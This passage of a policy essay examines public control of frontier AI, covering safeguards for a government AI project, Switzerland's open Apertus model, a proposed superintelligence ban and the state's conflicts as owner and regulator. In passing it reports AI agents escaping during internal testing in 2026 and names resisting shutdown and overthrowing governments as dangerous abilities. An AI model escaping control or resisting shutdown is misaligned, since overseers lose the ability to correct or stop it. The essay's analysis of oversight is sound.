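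The people running a single government project might still rush to beat China, and China might speed up in response. Auditors would also have no rival company's model to check the government's against. The people in charge could use the project to seize power, as Forethought warns, and a thief would need to break into only one place. *Soft nationalization* argues that the government is more likely to tighten its control step by step than to take over the whole industry at once, because the industry involves tens of thousands of people and more than $1 trillion in private funding.

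Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to forbid training a new model. Both leaders and technical staff could order an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that continuing was safe before each new stage. Staff would report on a model's capabilities at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever the model showed a capability listed as dangerous.

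The proposal recommends copying a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These safeguards would work better against accidents than against abuse. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, and two teams inside the project. If the danger came from the president or the project's director, most of the people who knew about it would work for them. Congress could add the 1946 duty to keep a bipartisan committee fully informed, and let staff take their concerns directly to that committee. Congress would also need to decide who could use the finished model, and for what, because even a safe model could help a government spy on its opponents.

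### A public model beside private ones

Switzerland has tried public ownership on a much smaller scale. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check how they made the model.

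Public bodies can use Apertus as a backup. A Swiss canton, for example, could run it on its own computers, where neither an American company nor US sanctions could shut it off. Because the weights are public, the Swiss government can't withdraw or secretly change other people's copies.

But Apertus is far from the frontier. Training it took less computing power than the EU's threshold for the most capable models, and its developers used up to 4,096 chips at a time, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI uses. Apertus is good enough for some translation and office work, but it does nothing to restrain the companies that build stronger models. A public model that matched theirs would cost billions, and its owners would have to decide whether the weights of such a capable model were safe to publish.

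### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders has also proposed that nobody, including the public, should own the most powerful AI. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity or the US government.

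The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. That agency would monitor models at every stage, including before release, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

The sponsors have good reason to act before systems are released, since the agents that escaped in 2026 were still in internal training and tests. The bill's main weakness is its definition of the systems it bans. Today's best models already match people on many kinds of mental work, and the ban also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so. A court might conclude that the bill outlaws products already on sale. The sponsors could avoid this by listing specific abilities, such as resisting shutdown,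 and the tests for them.

Their summary applies the ban to any "person or entity", which leaves it unclear whether the Pentagon would have to obey. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. If the final text does not name federal agencies, the law could end private work on superintelligence and leave the executive free to pursue its own.

A national ban would not bind China either, so the bill makes an international ban the aim of American foreign policy. An international ban would be easier to verify for large training runs, which need many chips, than for improvements to existing models.

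Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* shows that the idea was still being proposed after the election. Both of Sanders's bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and Trump could veto new versions.

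### The state as owner and as regulator

Sanders argues that his fund's decisions would be "accountable to the public". But the public's control would be indirect. Voters choose a president and senators, who choose commissioners, who influence directors, who supervise managers. A president might also increase his own control by removing commissioners. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent commissions while they were still challenging their dismissals in court.

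Elected governments already owned or ran the systems behind Robodebt, the Dutch benefit debts and the pooling of American records. That gave the people whose data was in those systems no say in how officials used it. They needed courts, reporters and independent legislators, as they would have if a company had run the systems.

A regulator usually has to publish its rules, give reasons for them and defend them in court, and the rules apply to every company. A government that owns a company can influence it with a private telephone call, but ownership gives it no power over other companies. The one real advantage of ownership is access to information. A director appointed by the government can see what the company is doing with a model months before release, while a regulator may hear about it only after something goes wrong. But a law can require that access too, as the EU's AI Act does for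 models on the market.

Being both owner and regulator also gives the state conflicting interests. Suppose a regulator considered delaying an OpenAI model for safety reasons, and the delay would cut the company's $852 billion value by a tenth. A 5% public stake would lose about $4.3 billion, while a 50% stake would lose $42.6 billion and give every household a reason to complain about its dividend. Sanders's bills conflict in this way, because the $7 trillion valuation depends partly on investors expecting the kind of AI he wants to ban.

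Kalash's non-voting fund would reduce this conflict, especially if its stake were small and the agencies that regulate and buy AI had no part in running the fund. It would spread some of the profits more widely, but Congress would still have to pass a law to limit what the companies build.
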